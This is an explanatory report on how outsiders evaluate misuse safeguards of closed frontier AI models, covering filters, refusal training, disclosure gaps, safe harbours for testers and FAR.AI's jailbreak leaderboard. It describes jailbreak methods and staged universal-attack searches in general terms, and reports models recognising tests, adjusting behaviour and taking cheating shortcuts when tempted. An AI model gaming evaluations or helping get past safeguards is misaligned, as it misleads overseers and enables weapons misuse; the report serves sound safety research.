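# Evaluating the Safeguards of Closed Frontier AI Models When Their Internals Are Undisclosed

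## What are safeguards, and what do developers keep undisclosed?

In AI safety, a safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering requests and answers. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as interventions that keep users from "eliciting harmful information or actions from models". This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons causes the most concern.

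Most of the strongest models are closed. Their developers do not release the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves, so outsiders can use these models only through a service run by the developer or a host. Government institutes, academics and contractors who want to test a closed model's safeguards therefore usually work as customers do. They send requests and read the responses without knowing how the developer built the model or what other systems sit between them and the model.

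### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model for help with a step in making a biological weapon. The user sends the request, with credentials that identify the account, to an endpoint, which is the provider's named address for requests to a model. The provider can turn the user away at this point, for instance by limiting the model to customers whose identity it has checked. The AI Security Institute calls such measures access safeguards, and uses the term system safeguards for measures that act on users who already have access.

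A request filter usually comes next. It is typically a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. The system blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen. A stricter threshold catches more disguised requests but also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from biology students.

If the request passes, it reaches the model along with a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions from the provider. The model may then refuse because of its refusal training, in which the developer rewarded it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, but unusual phrasing may fail to trigger it.

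Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another classifier or a second language model can monitor that text for signs of what the answer will contain. Providers often hide the reasoning from users or show only a summary, so an outside tester cannot read the monitored text.

The answer filter checks the model's output and can cut a reply off mid-sentence. In a comment on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, a reader described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reply stopped partway through a sentence about "biological monitoring", and the reader guessed that genetically engineered characters in the story had triggered a biology filter.

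Account-level enforcement is slower. The provider records flagged requests and can restrict or ban an account, sometimes because of a pattern across many requests that look harmless individually. The AI Security Institute also identifies maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective as attackers learn. Retraining a filter on newly found attacks would be an example.

Providers differ in which of these layers they run and in what order. Additional layers also help less if they fail on the same requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose the request filter, the refusal training and the answer filter each miss one harmful request in ten. If the misses are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If every request that gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add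 nothing. A tester who sees only final answers can measure the overall rate but cannot tell which layer produced it.

### The model and the system around it

The model is the weights, and the system is everything a request passes through. The system configuration is everything that shapes an answer at a given moment, including the weights, system prompt, filters, settings, serving software and the routing that decides which model handles a request. A provider can change most of these components without changing the model's name.

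A refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look much alike to a user, and providers are not obliged to indicate which one occurred. In the galactic empire case, a second commenter told them apart by the wording of the notice. When Claude Opus ends a conversation itself, the user sees a notice that Opus has ended it. The notice in this case instead mentioned a possible breach of the acceptable use policy, which pointed to the filter.

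The distinction also matters if someone steals the weights. Filters and account bans protect only the hosted service, so a thief can run the model without them and train it to stop refusing requests. Developers therefore treat securing the weights and preventing misuse through the service as separate problems.

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging input that gets past a system's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only a single question. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, although each study sets its own threshold for "most". Universal jailbreaks are more serious because a weapons project involves many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak does not have to find a new way past the safeguards for each one.

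Testers looking for jailbreaks can have three levels of access. With black-box access, they see only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as a filter's score. White-box access is full access to the internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

### Why the case for safety now rests on safeguards

Before 2025, developers could answer concerns about misuse without relying on their safeguards. They said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, so a failed filter would do little harm. According to the AI Lab Watch post, four developers abandoned that position within a few months: Anthropic in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent, Google DeepMind in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI, also in August, for Grok 4. Each company now said that its most powerful models might have biological capabilities that could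 substantially help extremists, though not states, make weapons.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and all twelve include measures against misuse of a deployed model. For example, under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Nine policies also commit developers to holding back a model if it develops dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

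The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if they approach a red line. Meanwhile, models have become more capable, and Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security. Because the dangerous capability is conceded and a pause is less likely, the argument that a public release is safe from misuse depends mostly on whether the safeguards work.

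### What developers publish and what they withhold

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a major release, describing their tests and precautions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed the contents of such documents, scoring thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and several others were stricter, but the team also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

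The table shows the usual pattern for closed frontier models. Its last column gives the scores of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in that order, on the nearest matching group of indicators. The scores are for their flagship models of May 2025 (Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3), which newer models have since replaced.

| Subject | Usually published | Usually withheld | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Kinds of input and output | Size, components, detailed design | 25%, 0%, 0% |
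| Training data | A few facts about how the developer gathers it | Amount, languages, subjects, licensed sources | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Compute | Sometimes the supplier | Amount used, hardware, energy, cost | 0%, 11%, 0% |
| Safeguard design | A list of measures, sometimes matched to risks | Detailed workings of filters, and when each is active | 80%, 40%, 80% |
| Internal test results | Capability scores, some risk results | Code and prompts, overlap between test and training data | 60%, 20%, 60% |

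The safeguards row has relatively high scores, but its indicators require little disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI earned four of the five points for listing their measures, matching them to risks, reporting some evaluation of how well the measures work, and describing how they protect the weights from theft. None of the thirteen companies earned the fifth point, which required releasing the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation of the safeguards.

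Prose descriptions vary just as much. The AI Lab Watch post credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with a reasonable outline of their classifiers and decent evidence of robustness, though not a full case for safety. Google DeepMind's report did not even specify that classifiers block bad outputs. xAI said that it had "filters" for weapons-related abuse but did not explain what they were. It also said that its model answered almost no harmful requests even without the filters. The post calls this claim dubious because the model still answered direct questions about making a nerve agent, but it acknowledges that xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrow.

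More recent grades do not change this picture much. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- each, while no other company scored above D+. The institute gives credit for published system prompts, incident reports and engagement with regulation, so a company can do well without disclosing anything about its architecture or compute.

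### When outsiders guess

Outsiders have to estimate what developers don't disclose, and their estimates of training compute show how wrong they can be. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a curve of the company's pretraining progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that labs rarely share such data. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

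Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of closed models from hardware and prices, was one of the people who had to revise. Nesov had guessed that initial training of the Opus 4.x models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the LessWrong forum, Nesov halved the number of chips and cut the estimate of the model's active parameters, the weights it uses for any one piece of text, from 650 billion to 450 billion. To make the new figures fit, Nesov also changed assumptions about the number format used in training, chip efficiency and the ratio of training text to model size, but a different mix of changes might have fitted equally well. Because Anthropic said "most", the compute used for any particular model is still a guess.

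Outsiders can estimate compute from physical traces, such as chip purchases and prices. They have less evidence for guessing a filter's threshold, and may never see a published figure to check their guess against.

### Reasons for secrecy, and for wanting more

Developers most readily acknowledge competition as a reason for secrecy. IT之家 reports that labs generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish published Anthropic's figure despite the competitive disadvantage because the matter had become too important to keep quiet. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers also have legal motives, since copyright suits discourage them from describing their training data and a published risk assessment could later help a plaintiff. They also found that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it, as one would expect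 if the information is commercially valuable.

Another argument for withholding details of safeguards is that disclosure helps attackers evade them. An attacker who knows what a filter looks for needs fewer attempts to get around it, and each failed attempt risks the loss of their account. This argument is strong for thresholds and the filters themselves, but much weaker for a general description. Wan and colleagues make this case about protections against theft of model weights, noting that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both described their protections well enough to earn the point for disclosure, with little apparent harm.

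IBM, which scored 95 out of 100, is their main evidence that secrecy is a choice. But IBM's flagship, Granite 3.3, is an open-weight model, and the company said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 cost about $10 million. Rivals have less to gain from IBM's secrets than from a frontier lab's. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything, but not what OpenAI or Google would lose by doing so.

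Private disclosure is the obvious compromise. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that not every party needs all of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reports that commitments and laws are also moving toward private disclosure, but objects that this cannot by itself earn public trust.

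Evaluators want more disclosure for practical reasons. In the procedure that the AI Security Institute recommends, the developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, by which kinds of attacker and under what assumptions. Without that statement, a tester can count successful jailbreaks but has no agreed standard for how many are too many. Wan and colleagues add that outsiders can hardly design a test for a measure if the developer does not say which risk it addresses. The AI Lab Watch post judged some companies' protections adequate if enabled, but said it was unclear whether they were running all the time. A tester with one account cannot find that out by sending more requests.

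## Which conclusions does the missing information block?

When a hosted model declines a request about nerve agents, the tester learns only that the system gave no help with that request on that occasion. Governments and customers usually want to know more, and may ask whether the system would still decline if a filter broke, whether the model has the knowledge to answer, whether a reworded request would get through, and whether another user's account would get the same refusal. Developers of closed models rarely disclose the facts needed to answer these questions.

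### Which layer refused?

A model's refusal and a filter's block can look alike. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) counts the difficulty of telling them apart among the main obstacles to rigorous testing. Outsiders cannot reliably attribute a closed system's behaviour to the language model inside it, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call the credit assignment problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Even web search, or the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, can change the reply. Michaelov and colleagues know of no reliable way around the problem. At best, an outsider can evaluate the product as a whole, if it stays the same for long enough, but cannot explain why it behaves as it does.

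For some purposes, only the behavior of the whole product matters, but a tester who sees only final answers can't tell what would happen if one part failed. In an invented example, two systems each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests, so the tester gives them the same score. Without any filters, the model in the first system would refuse 95 of those requests, and the model in the second would refuse only 40. If the filters fail, 5 requests get through in the first system and 60 in the second.

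This matters even when filters work, because a provider can switch them off for some customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model as Fable 5 under the name Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The later 5.2 versions follow the same arrangement. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the more permissive treatment applies mainly to biology and cybersecurity, the subjects in which an outside tester would most like to generalise from one version to the other. A high refusal rate on Fable might come almost entirely from a layer that Mythos customers do not have.

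It is also harder to say what counts as a refusal with Fable 5. When its safeguards trigger, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the tester may still get a helpful reply. Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that users complained in July that Fable 5 had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm needed a day to show that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus.

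The same post reports, citing the system card for Fable 5.1, that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. If that reading of the card is right, a tester who recorded those breaks as failures of Fable's weights would have blamed the wrong model. The system still failed, since a user who wanted the harmful answer got it either way. But the fix would be different, because more refusal training for Fable would not stop these breaks.

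### Protection or ignorance?

A vague or mistaken answer to a dangerous question is just as hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have held something back or the model may not know the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators cannot measure capability reliably if they can test only the commercial product, because its guardrails can hide what the model can do. A tester who can read the model's reasoning has a better chance of telling a refusal from a lack of ability, but many providers hide that text.

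In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose that developers run the same tests on two versions of a model and report both results. The pre-mitigation version has no safety measures and refuses nothing, and the developer should draw out its abilities as fully as possible. The post-mitigation version has its refusal training and filters. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum for public disclosure.

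To see what the second number adds, suppose testers ask two systems 100 dangerous questions and count the answers that would help an attacker.

| | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 12 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| System B | 85 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

An outsider who sees only the right-hand column would rate the systems equally safe. System A's safeguards stopped only 2 of the 12 useful answers. It scores well because its model can give few useful answers even without safeguards, so a jailbreak would gain an attacker almost nothing. System B's safeguards performed much better, stopping 75 of 85, but the case for releasing System B depends entirely on them, because anyone who gets past them has a model that answers 85 questions.

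The two systems also call for different decisions. By Bowen and colleagues' reasoning, a developer might safely release System A, but should treat its weak refusals as a warning to build better safeguards before its next, more capable model. System B may be acceptable as a hosted service with restrictions. Its developer should not give outsiders the weights, should be very careful about letting customers fine-tune it, and should spend heavily on preventing theft. If System B's refusals were weak too, the developer should not deploy it in any form until the safeguards improved. A model that lacked dangerous knowledge and refused well would probably be safe even with its weights published.

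The proposal is harder to carry out than it looks in the table. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so there may be no earlier version without safeguards to test, and they then have to build a "helpful-only" version. Developers' labels are also imprecise. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" Claude without stating how often it still refused, and Meta described cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused some requests. Leftover refusals and unskilful prompting both lower the pre-mitigation score, so even a well-run pre-mitigation test can underestimate what an attacker with unrestricted access could achieve.

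When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports, they wanted test results from both before and after mitigation, and OpenAI's system card for o1 came closest. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only after mitigation, Anthropic had tested only before, and most independent evaluators had worked with the post-mitigation version. Anthropic's paired releases have since offered a rough public comparison. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks with no cyber content. The gap measures how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users but doesn't estimate the harm they prevent. Mythos also isn't a true pre-mitigation model, since Anthropic lifted its safeguards only in some areas.

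### Has the system already seen the test?

Researchers publish jailbreaks partly so that developers will fix them. A developer can add the published prompts to the data used to train a model to refuse or a filter to block. The system should then do well on those prompts, but its performance on new prompts of the same kind depends on how broadly the training generalized. An outsider who knows nothing about the training data cannot tell how broadly it did. The transparency index found that companies usually don't disclose even the overlap between their own tests and their training data.

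Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after the Commerce Department's suspension. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind the suspension in over 99% of cases. This is a good result, but it covers only one technique, which the developer knew about when it built the classifier. It does not show how the system would respond to a different technique, or to a variant that differs enough from the original.

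Mixing published and new prompts in one test can hide the difference between their success rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patched system lets through 1% of published attack prompts and 30% of new ones. A test with 180 published prompts and 20 new ones would record about eight successes (180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.30 = 7.8), an attack success rate of roughly 4%. A reader would think the system was fairly robust, although an attacker who writes new prompts would succeed 30% of the time. A tester who knows which prompts are published can report the two rates separately without running more tests.

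Keeping a set of test prompts secret helps only for a while, because testing a hosted service requires sending the prompts to the developer whose safeguards are being tested. The developer may log them and, unless it has promised otherwise, may train on them. If the model scores better on the same prompts six months later, its safeguards may have improved in general, or the developer may have fixed the model's responses to those prompts and little else.

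### How the provider and the model treat a tester

Providers that enforce their rules at the account level cannot easily distinguish a careful evaluator from a criminal, since both send a long run of dangerous requests. Longpre and colleagues describe companies suspending researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban also distorts the data. If the tester worked up from mild requests to severe ones, the missing results are the ones that matter most. A subtler problem arises when a provider keeps a flagged account open but treats it more strictly, because later refusals then come from a stricter system than earlier ones.

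Testers sometimes get a system with weaker safeguards by agreement. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 in 2026, the cyber safeguards that protect public models such as Fable 5 were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is a sensible way to measure capability, and both sides knew about it. A provider could also apply stricter filters to accounts it recognised as evaluators', without telling them. Nothing in the sources on Fable and Mythos suggests that Anthropic did so, but a tester with a single known account could not rule it out.

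The model may also respond differently if it suspects a test. In May 2026, AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Its December follow-up, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), was based on testing before release. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网, in 96% of runs of one of those tests a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

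That figure comes from alignment testing, which examines whether a model misbehaves of its own accord, not from testing of misuse safeguards, which examines whether the system declines when a person asks for dangerous help. A model that considers whether a staged, tempting scenario is a test may still take a plain question about a pathogen at face value. Also, when a model considers that it might be in a test, that does not mean it acts on that possibility.

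There is less evidence about the effect on behaviour, and it is somewhat mixed. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three recent predecessors. The forum writer cheema (2026), who quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card gives almost no indication of the size or direction of the changes in behaviour.

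Another forum writer, peralice (2026), ran a direct experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When one added line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

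OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something different. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. These results may be compatible with peralice's, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" also hints at the objective.

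If something similar happens with misuse requests, tests could make the safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are. A model might refuse a question about toxins more often than it would for an ordinary user if it treats the question as a test of refusals, but answer more freely if it treats it as a chemistry exam. None of these experiments measured refusals of misuse, so the size of the effect is unknown. It should be smaller where a separate classifier does the blocking, because a classifier that only scores text is unlikely to adjust its scores based on who seems to be asking. An outside tester who does not know which layer refused cannot tell whether to expect this smaller effect.

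### Safe harbours for good-faith testers

Bans and legal threats are the part of this problem that companies could fix most easily. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to commit to two safe harbours. A legal one would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow agreed rules for reporting what they find, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The proposal follows the example of computer security, where the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors in 2022 not to charge researchers who probe systems in good faith to make them safer.

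The argument for both is that researchers avoid some work without them. Leading companies' terms of service forbid most tests of sensitive flaws. Researchers who fear losing an account they need for other work may choose milder attacks, or share a serious finding only with friends. If so, published research covers the most dangerous kinds of misuse least. Longpre and colleagues argue that company programmes that grant access to selected researchers do not solve this, because admission can depend on knowing the right employee and some applicants never get a reply.

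One objection is that malicious users would call themselves researchers. The proposal suggests that companies could either let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for accounts, or leave enforcement as it is and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The choice affects the test results, because a provider can recognise a vouched-for account and so could treat it differently. Under the appeals option, the tester looks like any other customer until the ban, but the ban interrupts the test.

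Longpre and a wider group took the idea further in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone whose product it affects. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, adopts part of this. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, and not to train on their test inputs without permission. The promise about training also affects whether repeating a test is useful. But companies set the criteria for evaluators applying for access, so the code does not give everyone with an account a general licence to test.

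Otherwise, developers have mostly widened access for people they choose, such as AISI and the first customers for Mythos 5. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators get inconsistent access, limited information that often can't be verified, and days to test when weeks would be better.

### Does an attacker face the same black box?

An outside test still measures the obstacle that a malicious user would meet, because that user doesn't know how the filters work either and also has to send requests and see what comes back. Knowing the internals might even make the test less realistic. This answers much of the concern about missing information.

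The reply is right about finding failures. If a tester with an ordinary account gets a usable harmful answer, and the judge has scored it correctly, the safeguards failed. The tester can conclude this without knowing which layer let the answer through or how the developer trained the model. Michaelov and colleagues likewise accept that, in science generally, a closed model is good enough for an existence proof, a demonstration that something can happen at least once.

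It is a much weaker defence of a test that found nothing, partly because attackers can have more time than testers. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) announced that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. That would deter many casual users, but a tester who gave up after an hour would have reported the newer system as secure, and a group intent on building a weapon can keep trying for much longer than several hours. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Bowen and colleagues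 therefore treat post-mitigation results as a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause.

A thief with the weights is not limited to black-box access, so the pre-mitigation score is the better guide to what the thief could do. Bowen and colleagues add that some companies may keep the unmitigated weights for research, so a thief might not have to train away the refusals.

Other attackers have special access without stealing a model. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models through a hosted service, and Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers easily bypassed the moderation meant to keep such training harmless. A dishonest employee at a company with access to Mythos 5 would face fewer safeguards than any member of the public. A tester who spent months on Fable 5 through an ordinary account without getting a harmful answer would learn very little about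 what that employee could do.

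## How is a safeguard tested through requests alone?

Testing a closed system from outside mostly means sending harmful requests, plain or disguised, and counting the answers that would help an attacker. That count is only one part of a proper evaluation. The AI Security Institute divides the evaluation into five steps for developers, and its paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template for them to use. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from the steps and is not part of the institute's guidance.

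| Step | The developer's task | What an outsider can do without the developer |
|---|---|---|
| State requirements | Say what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom | Work from published policies, or set a separate bar |
| Set out a plan | List the safeguards in the deployed system | Very little |
| Document evidence | Test single layers and the whole system | Attack the whole system |
| Plan reassessment | Decide how often to test again | Repeat the same attacks, without notice of changes |
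| Decide whether it suffices | Weigh the evidence and the plan together | Show that the safeguards fall short, but not that they suffice |

For the first step, the institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards. If a policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, and a test can show if they fail to. An outsider can derive requirements from any published policy in the same way but has to guess which attackers the developer had in mind. A developer that meant to stop only novices could fairly object to a test by professionals.

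The institute wants third parties to take part in the third step, by gathering evidence or by assessing what the developer has gathered. It accepts evidence such as attacks by human experts, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. It also suggests that developers show their final justification to third parties for criticism. Those third parties mainly read the justification, so they depend on what the developer chooses to include.

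### FAR.AI's test of seven models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit, published a large test that used only requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on seven closed models through their providers' services: Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 and 4.3. A system meets FAR.AI's own requirement, the Minimal Standard, if no known or easily found attack of the tested kinds reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

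The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half make the harmful purpose plain. The other half are technical and state no purpose. Some requests are dangerous only because of their stated intention, so the team chose technical requests whose content would itself be harmful. If someone asks how to get a gun in order to shoot at a crowd, removing the intention leaves an everyday question, and a model that answers it reveals little. Two outside experts rated each technical request. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and teaching uses.

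Before attacking, the team sent every request undisguised, ten times to each of the four newest models. Fable 5 never complied. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied in one of 360 attempts, and Grok 4.5 in 15. All four systems stopped nearly all the undisguised requests, and the differences between them appeared mainly under attack.

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, taken mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. It usually adapted them, because providers tend to block the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely. Some components carry the harmful request, while others add to it, disguise it or send a fixed follow-up message. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) assembled another 500 from components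 that tend to work.

Each attack then had to pass three stages, separately for every model and domain. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in the first stage and at least 12 of 24 new requests in the second. The third stage used all 72 requests in the domain, and FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). Automated judges scored the answers, and the team checked a sample by hand.

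Testing in stages saves a great deal of money. Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would take 540,000 conversations per model, while the first stage takes 60,000. An attack that works on 75% of requests has only roughly a 3% chance of failing the first stage. (These figures are not FAR.AI's, and the last one assumes that the attack's successes on different requests are independent.) The 75% threshold affects the results more, because an attack that succeeds on 50 of 72 requests about nerve agents adds nothing to the count.

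### Two systems broke and two held

The table gives the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Universal jailbreaks made up 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert attacks against Grok 4.5, and 2% and 46% of those against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would have found one for either model with little searching. FAR.AI estimates that finding one with its tools would cost less than $300 for either model, and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack tested.

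A newer version was not always safer. Ten of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

Biology was the best-protected domain overall, and random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four newest models. It was also the only domain in which all four providers rejected most of the undisguised requests (at least 80% each) before the model began to answer. Google and SpaceXAI rejected no explosives requests at that stage. This pattern suggests that early filters provide much of the protection. But OpenAI rejected fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests before GPT-5.6 Sol began to answer, and the search still found no universal jailbreak for that model in chemistry. Refusal training, an answer filter or both must have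 stopped the attacks, but FAR.AI could not tell which from outside.

The random and expert attacks succeeded most often in much the same domains. Timm and colleagues averaged the success rates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of five domains, which gave ten values for each kind of attack. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 means the orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The team concludes that the expert made fuller use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed, and did not find new kinds. If so, a random search, which takes few resources, can show which domains of a weak system need attention first, even though it badly underestimates how many attacks work.

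The test's design produced part of this agreement. The random draw and the red-teamer used the same components and spread their attacks evenly over the same 23 ways of carrying a request, so the red-teamer had little chance to find other kinds of weakness. The ten values also come only from the two models that broke. The correlation is not evidence that an expert with different methods would fail against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

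### Was the comparison fair?

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the test conditions as "identical". The requests and attacks were the same for the four newest models, but the full report lists several differences in how the team ran them.

Customers can choose how much a model reasons before it answers. FAR.AI ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Grok models at their highest level throughout, but used a medium level for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the first stage. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, according to Timm and colleagues, so the difference put the two models that did best at a disadvantage. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, found the same effect in Grok 4.1 Fast, where turning on reasoning cut the success rate of attacks made over several messages from 88% to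 43%. The difference in settings therefore probably didn't change the order of the models in FAR.AI's ranking. But a real attacker would pick the weakest setting, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low.

The maximum answer length also varied, from 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A low limit could hide a successful attack by cutting off the harmful part of the answer, which would have made Gemini look safer than it was. FAR.AI found possible cutoffs in fewer than 0.1% of cases, too few to matter.

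FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the three newest models in the week of 13 July, although the report's summary dates all the results to the later week. Google could have changed its filters in between, and Fable 5 had only just returned from its suspension, with an added classifier. The two-week gap is unlikely to explain the difference between 231 universal jailbreaks and none, but each result describes a system as it was in the week it was tested.

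FAR.AI's exclusion of adaptive attacks, which query the target repeatedly and use its replies to improve the next attempt, matters more than these settings. Searching this way for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore inflates the apparent robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol most. The poor results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still hold, since fixed attacks are enough to break both models.

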